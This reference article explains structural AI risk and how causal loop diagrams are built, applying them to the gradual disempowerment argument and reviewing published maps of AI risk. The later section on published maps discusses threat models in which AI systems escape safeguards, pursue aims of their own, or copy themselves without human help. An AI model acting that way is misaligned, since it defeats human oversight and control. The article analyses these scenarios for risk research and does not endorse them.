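# Causal loop mapping and participatory modelling of structural AI risk

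## What structural AI risk is and why it is described as feedback

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises from how artificial intelligence and its social, economic and political setting shape each other. It differs from the two dangers that dominate public discussion, which are AI systems malfunctioning and people using them to do harm. Examples would be an arms race that neither side wanted and a labour market in which workers slowly lose their bargaining power. Because the influence runs in both directions, researchers often describe these cases as feedback, and some draw the feedback as a map of variables and arrows, which is called causal loop mapping. Participatory modelling means drawing these maps together with people who know the system or have to live in it.

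### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into two groups. Misuse covers people who apply AI unethically, such as by faking a video of a politician. Accident covers systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that these categories leave out a great deal. They pointed out that both focus attention on the last step of a causal chain, either the person who did the harm or the machine that failed. The remedies that come to mind are then ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous products and punishment of the culprit.

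Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to make it plausible that a technology can contribute to a catastrophe when it works as designed and nobody misuses it.

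Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for a structural cause by asking whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved differently, for example if an engineer had been more careful or a user less malicious. If so, the cause lies in the situation that all the actors faced. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

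Structural AI risk covers both how AI changes the setting it is used in and how that setting shapes AI. For example, if better sensing and data analysis let one state track another's nuclear missiles and submarines, both have reason to strike early in a crisis, and a resulting war need not involve any AI system. Commercial and organisational pressures can also affect how AI is built. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

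### A perspective or a category

The Uber crash was an accident that also had structural causes, so it does not fit a strict division of AI risk into accident, misuse and structure. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is primarily a perspective, a way of examining any risk by asking which incentives push even competent and well-meaning people towards harmful choices. They still name two groups of cases: AI risks with structural causes, and risks outside AI that AI partly causes, such as the nuclear example. Both groups overlap with accident and misuse.

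If any risk can be examined structurally, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk "is structural". One can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how far changing them would reduce it. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger nevertheless used the word as a category a little later. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he estimated that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) is structural, and compared it to climate change. His estimate is clear enough if "structural" means "mostly due to incentives", but it then depends on what counts as "mostly", and nobody has said how to measure that.

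The category is still used in work on managing AI risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks as things that organisations need to manage. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the counterfactual test to define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. They add that their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything. They leave structural risks out of their technical programme because these often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily supply. This follows from the definition, since one organisation's good conduct cannot prevent a harm that no single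 change of behaviour would have prevented.

### Feedback, stocks, flows and delays

Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed the two directions of influence in turn. Together they form a loop, because AI changes the setting and the changed setting alters how people build and use AI. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, therefore added harmful feedback loops as a separate category. His main example is the technological race. Companies that fear falling behind release systems sooner and may skimp on safety. Governments that fear falling behind other states put more public money into AI, which intensifies the competition between companies. Kilian concedes that it is somewhat hard to say which cause came first in such a loop.

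Feedback occurs when a change in some quantity has effects that change the same quantity again. In a reinforcing loop, these effects amplify the original change. For example, £1,000 saved at 5 per cent earns £50 in the first year and £52.50 in the second, because the balance has grown. A reinforcing loop can also drive a decline, as when withdrawals from a bank frighten other customers into withdrawing their money. In a balancing loop, the effects counteract the original change. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room has warmed. Neither term implies that a loop is good or bad, since a balancing loop can keep a bad situation in place as firmly as a good one.

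A bathtub illustrates the remaining terms. The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and empties. If the tap delivers 10 litres a minute and the drain takes 8, the tub gains 2 litres a minute. If the tap is turned down to 9, the tub still gains 1 litre a minute. Someone who watches only the tap may believe the problem is shrinking while the water keeps rising.

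A delay is the time between a cause and its effect. Stocks create delays because they change only as fast as their flows allow, and Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* describes stocks as the source of a system's inertia and memory. Delay in a balancing loop tends to produce oscillation. In *Places to Intervene in a System*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows recalls a shower in an old London hotel whose temperature took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so she kept overcorrecting and the water swung between hot and cold.

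Delay does more harm when a reinforcing loop is also running. If a harm doubles every year and a legislature needs three years to notice it and pass a law, the harm will be eight times its original size when the law passes. Like the water in the bathtub, the number of people who can do a job without AI is a stock, which training fills and retirement drains. If firms stop training beginners, little seems to change at first because the experienced staff remain. Once the shortage shows, refilling the stock takes as long as training does.

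### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential attempt to describe AI risk in these terms. It hypothesises that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. This could happen without a machine rebellion or a sudden leap in capability.

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the present, in which economies, cultures and states give people a fair part of what they want. The paper calls this alignment, without claiming that it is just. People maintain it partly on purpose, through votes, strikes and boycotts, but most of it, the paper argues, arises unintentionally because these systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and labour has received about 60 per cent of that output for over a century,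 so firms mostly serve people who earn their money by working. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a soldier can refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, and one that ruined its community tended to disappear along with it.

AI could remove the need for human work because it may compete across nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more demanding ones. Firms that insist on close human supervision would then lose to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Expectations alone can start the process. If people believe that a skill will soon be worthless, they and their employers stop investing in it, which makes the switch to AI more likely. The decline may also be hard to recognise at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages rise for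 a time as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

Their nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, a government that relies more on oil or similar income than on taxes and so has less need to respond to its citizens. The parallel supports the direction of the argument, but it covers only revenue. Rentier states still depend on human police and clerks, so the parallel cannot show what happens when that dependence ends too.

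Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between domains carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. People who lose their wages can vote for a government that taxes AI profits and shares them out, but companies can also use their money to shape politics. The tobacco industry did this for decades, swaying both law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on policy and opinion, win friendlier rules and grow richer still, which is a reinforcing loop. Redistribution would also make citizens who once funded the state depend on its payments, giving the state economic leverage over them just as its own reasons to listen to them were weakening. The state would also take on the burden of keeping the economy aligned. If all three domains drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit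 and colleagues argue that this could be permanent.

In this argument, dependence on people has created balancing feedback loops, in which a state that neglects its citizens loses revenue and cooperation and has to change course. AI weakens those loops and strengthens reinforcing ones. Later writers have described particular links. *Memetic Capture* (2026) traces a loop from distorted culture through distorted politics and economic regulation to faster AI adoption and back to culture, and treats culture as the entry point. Because a closed loop has no natural starting point, calling culture the entry point requires evidence that the disturbance starts there. The passage cites only one book chapter, from 2014, for its claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections.

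Showing that disempowerment would be permanent takes a separate argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both the loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it, and cautions that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment. A country may depend heavily on AI and still be able to reverse course.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a more fundamental, sociological objection. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues use only feedback that makes matters worse and picture a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects mobilisation, countermobilisation and open conflict well before the end state. Taken literally, the first charge is too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI weakening balancing loops, and they do discuss protest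 and regulation. They say little, however, about new opposition that the loss of influence would itself provoke. They expect companies' political spending and AI-assisted surveillance to weaken such opposition, while Jedlička expects it to change the course of events. The disagreement is about loop dominance, meaning which of several competing loops governs behaviour at a given time, and neither side has measured the loops.

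### What a model is for

Whether a drawing or a simulation could settle such a disagreement depends on what it is used for. A model can suit one purpose but not another, so each claim about what it can do needs its own justification.

The most familiar use of a model is to predict what will happen, how much and by when, for example that labour's share of US output will fall below 40 per cent by a given year. Events then show whether the prediction was right. Kulveit and colleagues describe what could happen if certain pressures continue, without making predictions of this kind. Jedlička calls such accounts forecasts and finds them unlikely, so part of his objection assumes that Kulveit and colleagues are making predictions, which they do not clearly claim to do.

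An explanatory model identifies the mechanism that produces a pattern. In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) distinguished explanation from prediction and listed sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model. Thompson and Derr (2009) replied in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* that giving prediction only a minor role in judging explanations contradicts centuries of scientific practice. An explanation of why rentier states neglect their people need not predict the date of the next crackdown, but it should imply that if a state starts to depend on taxes, it will, other things equal, become more responsive to its citizens. A map of AI risk must also imply conditional statements like this to explain anything.

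When a model is used to compare policies, the ranking matters more than the absolute numbers. If a model overstates job losses by the same amount under two tax schemes, the better scheme still comes out ahead. The ranking can be wrong, though, if the model omits a feedback loop that only one scheme sets off, such as the dependence on the state that redistribution might create. For structural AI risk, Pilditch (2024) notes in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that researchers favour simulation for thorough quantitative analysis of complex systems, but that the complex-systems approach can also serve as a theoretical lens.

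A group can also build or study a model to reach a shared understanding of where its members' assumptions differ. A trade unionist and a software executive may agree that AI will change work, but find when they draw the arrows that only one of them thinks falling wages will reduce what people can buy. The exercise has worked if each can then explain the other's model, though this does not make either model correct, and a group can fully agree on a model that is wrong.

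## How a causal loop diagram is built and read

A causal loop diagram is a drawing of variables and signed arrows that shows the feedback loops in a system. It grew out of system dynamics, a method the engineer Jay Forrester founded in the 1950s for simulating stocks, flows and feedback on a computer. Modellers first used the drawings to explain finished simulations to people who would not read the equations, but many groups now draw them without planning a simulation. Each arrow means that if one quantity rises, another will end up higher, or lower, than it would otherwise have been.

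### The question, the boundary and the variables

The modeller begins with a question, because the question determines what to leave out. According to The Systems Thinker's *Guidelines for Drawing Causal Loop Diagrams*, a company would do better to ask what would follow from switching to a marketing-led strategy than to try to understand its planning process. Similarly, "How could people lose political influence as AI replaces their work?" is a workable question, but "How does AI affect society?" is too broad. The question also needs a time horizon, which affects what the modeller treats as a variable. A factory's capacity can be treated as constant over a few weeks but not over twenty years.

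The next step is to set the boundary, which Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, defines as a border around the parts of a system that generate the behaviour of interest. A practical test in The Systems Thinker is to imagine doubling or halving a variable and to leave it out if the outcome would hardly change. Some variables strongly affect the system but are not affected by it, and Ford calls these exogenous. In a map of one small country's labour market, for example, the world price of computer chips would be exogenous.

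A variable is anything that can rise or fall. "Parliament passes an AI law" is an event, so the modeller would write "strictness of AI law" instead. "Technology" is too vague because it is unclear what a fall in technology would mean. The Systems Thinker's *Selecting Variable Names for Causal Loop Diagrams* recommends nouns that imply no direction, because the arrows already show the direction of change. "Unemployment" is therefore a better variable than "rising unemployment", since a fall in "rising unemployment" is hard to interpret. Time is also unsuitable as a variable because it does not cause change. A river that rises for hours after heavy rain does so because of the added water.

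### Arrows, signs and delays

A plus sign on an arrow means that a rise in the cause makes the effect higher than it would have been, and a minus sign means that it makes the effect lower. The words "than it would have been" matter wherever a flow fills a stock. Turning a bathtub's tap down slightly may still leave the water rising, but the arrow from tap to water has a plus sign because the tub now holds less than it would have. Ford's shorter definition of a plus sign, that the two variables move in the same direction, fails here. *The Young Adult Sleep model*, a causal loop diagram of young people's mental health, includes the comparison with what would have happened in its definition. Some practitioners write "s" for same and "o" for opposite instead. Sterman rejects these letters in The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part I* because they do not fit arrows that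 run from a flow to a stock.

Sometimes an arrow seems to need both signs. A higher price may raise a firm's revenue or lower it, depending on how many customers leave. Sterman resolves this by looking for two paths behind the one arrow. A higher price raises the revenue from each unit sold and lowers the number of units sold, so each path has a clear sign.

Arrows must also stand for causes. Ice-cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, but an arrow from the first to the second would wrongly imply that selling less ice cream would reduce murders. In most social systems nobody can run an experiment to test whether one thing causes another, so an arrow records what the people who drew it believe. *Long drives and red tape*, a study of rural veterans' access to primary care, uses "causal" to mean the direction in which participants think an influence runs, without implying formal causal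 inference.

If an effect takes a long time to appear, the modeller draws two short parallel lines across the arrow or writes "delay" beside it. In *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part II*, published in The Systems Thinker, Sterman distinguishes physical delays, such as the time between an order and its delivery, from delays in information. He also recommends separate variables for a condition and for people's perception of it. Managers may still think well of their firm's products long after customers have stopped. Similarly, legislators respond to the job losses they know about, and their information may be a year old.

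### Tracing the loops

Once the arrows are in place, the modeller looks for loops, which are closed chains of arrows that carry a variable's effects back to it. The fast way to classify a loop, as Sterman calls it, is to count its minus signs. The loop is reinforcing if the number is even, including zero, and balancing if it is odd. This works because each minus sign reverses the direction of a change and a second reversal restores it, so the loop's sign is the product of its arrows' signs. Because people easily mislabel an arrow or miscount, Sterman prefers to imagine a small rise in one variable and trace its effects around the loop. If they lead to a further rise in that variable, the loop is reinforcing.

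Replacing a variable with its opposite does not change whether a loop is reinforcing or balancing. Suppose a fall in a company's returns leads to layoffs, and layoffs damage employees' confidence. If the modeller replaces "layoffs" with "hires", the arrows into and out of the variable both change sign, as The Systems Thinker's *Anatomy of a Reinforcing Loop* explains. The number of minus signs in the loop therefore stays even or odd, as it was before.

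Every balancing loop pushes the system towards a particular state, called its goal. Sterman advises modellers to show the goal as a separate variable in the diagram, because this prompts people to ask who sets it. By convention, modellers label each loop with R for reinforcing or B for balancing, a number and a short name.

### A map of gradual disempowerment

The map below was drawn for this reference, but Kulveit and colleagues argue for most of its arrows. Three of its nine variables need a definition. "People's income share" is the part of national income that reaches people other than the owners of AI. "Protective policy" is the strictness of rules that limit how far AI may replace people at work and in culture. "Lobbying" means lobbying against such rules.

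*Challenges for gatekeeping*, which maps a health-care pilot in rural China, lists every link in a table along with the loops it belongs to, so that others can trace the diagram back to the interviews. The same kind of table can be used for a map of structural AI risk.

| Cause | Effect | Sign | Delay | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI substitution for human work | People's income share | − | | R1 |
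| People's income share | Citizens' political influence | + | yes | R1 |
| Citizens' political influence | Protective policy | + | | R1, R3 |
| Protective policy | AI substitution for human work | − | | R1, R2, B1 |
| AI substitution for human work | AI owners' wealth | + | | R2 |
| AI owners' wealth | Lobbying | + | | R2 |
| Lobbying | Protective policy | − | | R2 |
| AI's share of cultural production | People's ability to coordinate | − | | R3 |
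| People's ability to coordinate | Citizens' political influence | + | | R3 |
| Protective policy | AI's share of cultural production | − | | R3 |
| AI substitution for human work | Public opposition | + | yes | B1 |
| Public opposition | Protective policy | + | yes | B1 |

Loop R1 runs through income. If AI replaces more human work, people's share of income ends up lower, citizens have less political influence, protective policy is weaker, and AI replaces still more work. The loop has two minus signs. The signs alone would let it run the other way just as readily. If a country tightened its rules, AI would replace less work, people's share of income would be higher, citizens would have more influence, and the rules would become stricter again. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic because they expect competition between firms and between states to keep increasing the amount of work AI replaces.

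In loop R2, substitution makes the owners of AI richer, so they spend more on lobbying, which weakens protective policy and increases substitution further. This loop also has two minus signs, one on the arrow from lobbying to policy and one on the arrow from policy to substitution.

Loop R3 runs through culture. As AI produces more of what people read and watch, people find it harder to coordinate, they lose political influence, the rules weaken, and AI's share of culture grows. The spiral in *Memetic Capture* is similar, but it passes through economic regulation and general AI adoption before returning to culture. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which deals with the environmental risks of AI, describes another similar loop. People use AI to spread misinformation about climate science, public demand for environmental regulation weakens, and the resulting deregulation benefits the people who spread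 the misinformation. Unlike R3, that loop requires someone who intends to mislead.

Loop B1 is the only balancing loop. Substitution provokes public opposition, opposition strengthens protective policy, and policy reduces substitution, so the loop has one minus sign. Its unstated goal is the amount of substitution that the public will tolerate. Adding that goal to the map would raise the question of what sets it, and culture is a plausible answer. People who grew up with AI teachers and AI entertainers might tolerate far more substitution than their parents did, and B1 would then settle at a higher level even though none of its arrows had changed.

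The map marks a delay wherever Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives a reason for one. Opposition may come late because a growing economy can hide the loss of influence, and regulators may respond more slowly than the technology spreads. The delay between income and influence rests on their remark that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. B1 contains two delays and R2 none, which suggests that lobbying could act before opposition does. Judging how strongly each loop acts would require numbers.

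### What happens if AI helps people coordinate

The minus sign on the arrow from AI's share of culture to people's ability to coordinate is the least certain sign in the map. If AI instead helps people coordinate, by translating between groups, summarising long disputes and helping strangers to organise, the sign becomes a plus. R3 then has only one minus sign left, which makes it a balancing loop. A rise in AI's share of culture would strengthen coordination, political influence and protective policy, and the policy would bring AI's share back down.

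This differs from renaming a variable. If the modeller replaced "people's ability to coordinate" with "fragmentation of the public", two signs would change and R3 would stay reinforcing. A new belief about the world changes only one sign, which is enough to turn a reinforcing loop into a balancing one. Anyone can test the other arrows the same way by asking which sign, if wrong, would reverse a loop's type, and how sure people are of that sign.

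Kulveit and colleagues give reasons for both signs. They expect AI to enable polarising narratives and more capable propaganda, which would make coordination harder. They also recommend investment in tools for collective cooperation and bargaining, and in AI delegates that represent people's interests. Both effects may well be real, in which case Sterman's remedy for price and revenue applies, and the link is split into two paths. AI-made culture weakens coordination on one path by eroding shared facts, and strengthens it on the other by making organising easier. The map would then have one reinforcing and one balancing loop in place of R3. However, a bargaining tool is not really cultural production. If it became a separate variable that nothing else in the map influenced, it would raise coordination from outside, and R3 would stay reinforcing.

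A sign can also change over time. *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) gives the example of yeast, whose concentration at first speeds up its growth and later slows it. In its proposed labelling scheme, U marks a loop of unknown polarity, while Ru and Bu mark loops that are predominantly reinforcing or balancing over a simulation. Without a simulation, R3 could only be labelled U.

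### How much supports each arrow

Kulveit and colleagues argue for these effects using economic reasoning, a few statistics and historical parallels, without measuring any of them. This support is much stronger for some arrows than for others.

Labour's share of US output barely moved while machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, which is evidence against a minus sign on the arrow from substitution to people's income share. The minus sign therefore depends on AI being different, a claim that Kulveit and colleagues take from the economists Korinek and Stiglitz. It also assumes that few people own the AI. They accept that people might still benefit through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income. In their simplified model, wages rise before they collapse, so an arrow from substitution to wages would start with a plus and end with a minus. A single minus sign is easier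 to defend for income share, which can shrink even while wages grow.

The arrow from substitution to AI owners' wealth is easier to accept, though the owners may change. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. The tobacco industry's long campaign against regulation supports the next two arrows, from wealth to lobbying and from lobbying to weaker policy. Its influence had limits, since many countries eventually tightened their smoking laws. Companies that build AI have a similar reason to resist regulation, and companies with heavy investments in frontier AI own most of the largest social media sites, which gives them a way to shape public opinion as well as law.

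The historical evidence for the arrow from income share to political influence is fairly good, but it is about what the state needs from its citizens, which is different from what they earn. Rentier states neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need, while states that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. The second case involves a growing need, so it doesn't establish that rights disappear once the need fades. Courts, constitutions and habit may keep them in place.

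Citizens with more influence will obtain more protective policy only if they want it. Some may prefer cheaper services, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, since it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural shifts. On the arrow from policy to substitution, they expect companies to try harder to get around a rule the more value they lose by following it, and they regard limits on AI as mostly stopgaps. Some protections encourage substitution, because minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions make people more expensive to employ and do little to the price of software. The minus sign on this arrow is justified only because the map defines protective policy as limits on AI. The arrow from policy to AI's share of culture has thin support, namely the general observation that governments fund the arts,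 set school curricula and decide which forms of expression are legal.

The plus sign between people's ability to coordinate and their political influence is reasonable, because the threat of protest and revolt has long restrained governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect this effect to fade as AI surveillance lets states predict unrest and shut it down.

The first two arrows of B1 come from an objection that Kulveit and colleagues raise against their own argument, that people would notice what was happening and resist. They answer that people might not, and they offer no case in which AI substitution produced opposition strong enough to change policy, or failed to. Opposition also has to work through votes, strikes and campaigns, which are part of the political influence that R1 and R3 reduce. If the modeller replaced the arrow from opposition to policy with one from opposition to political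 influence, B1 would still be balancing, but it would depend on the same arrow as R1 and R3.

### Hidden variables and the boundary

Each arrow in the map stands for a longer chain of causes and effects. For example, the arrow from substitution to income share leaves out the fall in demand for workers and its effect on wages. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025), a mathematical treatment of these diagrams, shows that this shortcut is valid because the sign of a chain is the product of the signs of its links. Software can therefore replace a chain with one implied arrow or find that chain in a larger diagram. Sterman recommends that modellers do this by hand, spelling out the intermediate steps until the audience can follow the reasoning without help and then replacing them with one arrow.

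Folding preserves the sign but can hide the step where the argument might fail. For example, a single arrow from income to political influence leaves out the state's reliance on its citizens' taxes. People would keep their income but lose their influence if they lived well on dividends from AI companies and the state took its revenue directly from those companies. Substitution also hides a step. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the people in such teams defer to the AI's values, and the teams still outperform people who work without AI, important work could drift away from human values even though everyone in the teams is still paid. To represent that, the map would need a path from AI use to lost influence that does not go through income.

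The boundary has a larger effect on what the map seems to show. All four loops pass through protective policy because of which nine variables are in the map, so this pattern is not evidence that policy controls everything. The map leaves out, for example, the cycle in which people stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace. If "investment in human skills" were added as a tenth variable, substitution would lower investment and lower investment would raise substitution. This reinforcing loop has two minus signs and runs without any change in policy.

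Progress in AI is also outside the map's boundary. The map has no variable for how capable the systems are and is drawn on the assumption that they keep improving. Jedlička finds the same assumption in the written accounts of gradual disempowerment. Progress belongs in the map under the doubling-or-halving test, because substitution would surely slow if progress halved. One could draw it as an exogenous variable with an arrow into substitution, or also add an arrow from AI owners' wealth to progress, because owners can reinvest their profits. The second arrow would create another reinforcing loop that bypasses policy.

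Redistribution is a third omission. If protective policy taxed AI to fund payments to citizens, the payments would raise people's income share and so their political influence, which would strengthen the policy and form a reinforcing loop. But the payments would also create the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn of, which would weaken that influence and form a balancing loop.

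Every addition makes the diagram harder to read. Sterman notes that short-term memory holds five to nine items and advises modellers to show a series of small diagrams instead of one comprehensive one. Critics cite the UK government's 2007 obesity map, a famous causal loop diagram with very many variables, as an example of a "horrendogram".

### Influence diagrams, Bayesian networks and theories of change

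People sometimes call a causal loop diagram an influence diagram, and Barbrook-Johnson and Penn note in *Systems Mapping*, a handbook of causal mapping methods, that Bayesian networks go by that name too. In decision analysis, an influence diagram is more specifically a diagram of a decision, the uncertain events that bear on it and the result the decision-maker values, usually drawn as a rectangle, ovals and a diamond. Its arrows must not form a loop. A minister deciding whether to tax AI profits could draw one, attach probabilities and values, and work out which choice has the best expected result. The nine-variable map has no decision-maker and no measure of a good result, so it cannot be used to work out the best choice in this way.

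A Bayesian network gives each variable a set of possible states and a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing into it. In an example from Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, good river flow gives a 90 per cent chance that a reservoir's storage is good and a 10 per cent chance that it is medium. A user can fix the state of one variable and see how the probabilities of all the others change, or start from an outcome and reason back to its likely causes. The tables also allow for influences missing from the diagram, because an outcome can keep some probability when all its listed causes are absent.

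These calculations require a network without loops, but loops are the main feature of a causal loop diagram. The usual solution is to copy the variables for successive years, so that substitution in one year affects income in the next, and policy two years later affects substitution after that. The tables also grow quickly. In the map above, protective policy receives arrows from political influence, lobbying and opposition. If each of these had three states, experts would have to give a probability for every state of policy in each of 27 combinations.

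A theory of change describes how an intervention is expected to work, typically from inputs and activities through outputs and outcomes to long-term impacts. In one diagram reproduced by Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, funding for Ethiopian schools leads to new textbooks and better teacher training, which lead to better learning. Most such diagrams run in one direction, although the handbook encourages people to add feedback and to write down how an intervention might achieve nothing or do harm. A theory of change for a tax on AI profits might run from the tax to public revenue, to payments, to household income and then to greater political influence for citizens. It would probably leave out the companies' lobbying against the tax and the citizens' growing dependence on the payments, because neither is part of the tax's purpose.

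## Published causal maps of AI risk

Until the early 2020s, researchers who mapped AI risk mostly asked how a single very powerful system might escape human control. The arrows in their maps run one way, from causes to a catastrophe. Maps with feedback loops became more common as researchers paid more attention to structural risk. Nobody has yet based such a map on measurements of AI's effects. The mapmakers drew on earlier publications, expert opinion or their own reasoning, and some wanted only to show where people disagree.

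### Maps of superintelligence and misalignment

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, mapped how people might build an AI far more capable than themselves and then lose control of it. Their main tool was the fault tree, which engineers use to study how an industrial plant or an aircraft might fail. The analyst starts from the unwanted event and works backwards, asking at each step what would have to happen first. Some events lead to the next step only in combination, while others are enough alone. If an AI escapes only when two independent safeguards both fail, and each fails one time in ten, the chance of escape is 1 in 100. If either failure is enough, the chance is 19 in 100.

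Barrett and Baum took the structure of their model from the published literature on superintelligence. They added influence diagrams to cover interventions that might prevent a catastrophe, and presented the model as a version 1.0 for others to extend.

A fault tree is less suited to structural causes. The figure of 1 in 100 holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If a race between companies weakens both safeguards at once, they will tend to fail together, and the chance of escape moves towards 1 in 10. An analyst can add the race to the tree as a common cause, but the tree cannot show weaker safeguards speeding up the race in turn. The scenarios that Barrett and Baum studied also depend on a reinforcing loop, in which an AI builds a more intelligent AI, which builds a still more intelligent one. A fault tree can only represent this loop as an event that happens or does not.

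*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps disagreements rather than events. Its boxes contain questions, such as whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly or whether the first AI with general human-level ability will pursue goals like a single agent. The arrows show which answers favour which other answers, scenarios and research approaches. Cottier and Shah wanted researchers who disagree about AI to find the specific question that divides them. They warned that the arrows stand for evidence and loose relations, so a reader may reject the reasoning beside an arrow and take another path through the map.

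One box, labelled "Creeping failure?", describes a possibility close to gradual disempowerment, in which small problems could accumulate because the economic benefits of using more AI outweigh the harm at each step. Most of the map, however, concerns AI systems that work against people. A reader commented that the map left out misuse, structural risk, and human factors such as whether AI researchers will be careful without outside pressure.

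Another reader asked why an arrow led from goal-directed AI to a box about people losing out economically. One of the mapmakers replied that it was hard to be certain of the original reason after a few months, and offered a new one. The mapmaker also explained that a different arrow was missing because the connection was too weak to justify the clutter, so a missing arrow in this map does not always mean that its makers saw no connection. A table with a reason for every link, like the one for the health-care pilot in rural China, would have preserved both decisions.

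Clarke, Cottier, Englander and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, expanded this map after an extensive literature review and discussions with experts. The new map covers the routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of progress, whether training could produce AI systems with aims of their own, the effects of safety research, and how people could lose control. They built it in software that accepts probability estimates. They planned to collect these from experts, let users substitute their own, and draw random values many times to see how often each outcome occurs. A company could then estimate, for example, the value of a particular line of safety research if computer chips improve faster than expected.

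An arrow in the MTAIR model means that learning about one thing should change a person's estimate of another, whether or not one causes the other. The model could therefore include an arrow from ice-cream sales to murders, which a causal loop diagram must leave out. Anyone using the model to work out what a policy would change has to check which arrows are causal.

The MTAIR model is also acyclic, meaning no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The race to build high-level machine intelligence is one of the model's inputs, so in the model nothing the race causes can affect the race itself. Such a model is hard to quantify even without loops, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophe scenarios as still limited.

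In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) presented a method for identifying early warning signs of rapid AI progress. They combined experts' opinions with collaboratively built causal graphs to identify milestones and the relations between them, and illustrated the method with the harms of language models and progress towards high-level machine intelligence. If many later milestones depend on an early one, regulators have a reason to watch for it, even without an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

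*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses flowcharts to trace six risks, including gradual loss of control, from hazard to harm. The format suits biological weapons well, with a capable model as the hazard, the release of a pathogen as the event and mass casualties as the consequence. Chin notes that structural risks often arise through feedback and cascading effects, and recommends analysing them with techniques such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding how accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended.

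### Kilian's two loops and risk index

Kilian, who treats the technological race as a feedback loop, sorts structural risks into three categories: structural causes that come before an AI hazard, AI systems that disturb the setting around them, and harmful feedback loops. His main example of a structural cause is software developers' custom of publishing their work for anyone to use. If a company publishes a powerful AI model this way, hostile states and criminals get it at the same time as everyone else. They can remove its safeguards with a little further training, and the company cannot recall a dangerous version.

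Kilian's example of an AI system disturbing its setting is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He argues that they make users' preferences more predictable and often more extreme. His evidence on the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election is weak because he relies mainly on widely held beliefs. Trust in news may also have declined for other reasons, so an arrow from algorithms to distrust would need support from studies that separate these causes.

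Kilian sees trust, power and incentives as drivers of all three categories, and he traces them from individuals through companies and states to the whole world. His example causal loop diagram combines these drivers with accidents and misuse, and contains two reinforcing loops, which he calls the information ecosystem loop and the power asymmetry loop.

His discussion suggests how each loop could work. People distrust their sources of information, and cheap AI tools help hostile groups spread disinformation. Governments respond with AI-generated messages, which makes people trust what they read even less. Between states, distrust leads one government to put untested AI into its defences, which shifts the balance between attack and defence and gives its rivals more reason for distrust. The diagram also shows that these slow changes in trust and power could make immediate dangers more likely,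 such as an AI system that copies itself and adapts without human help.

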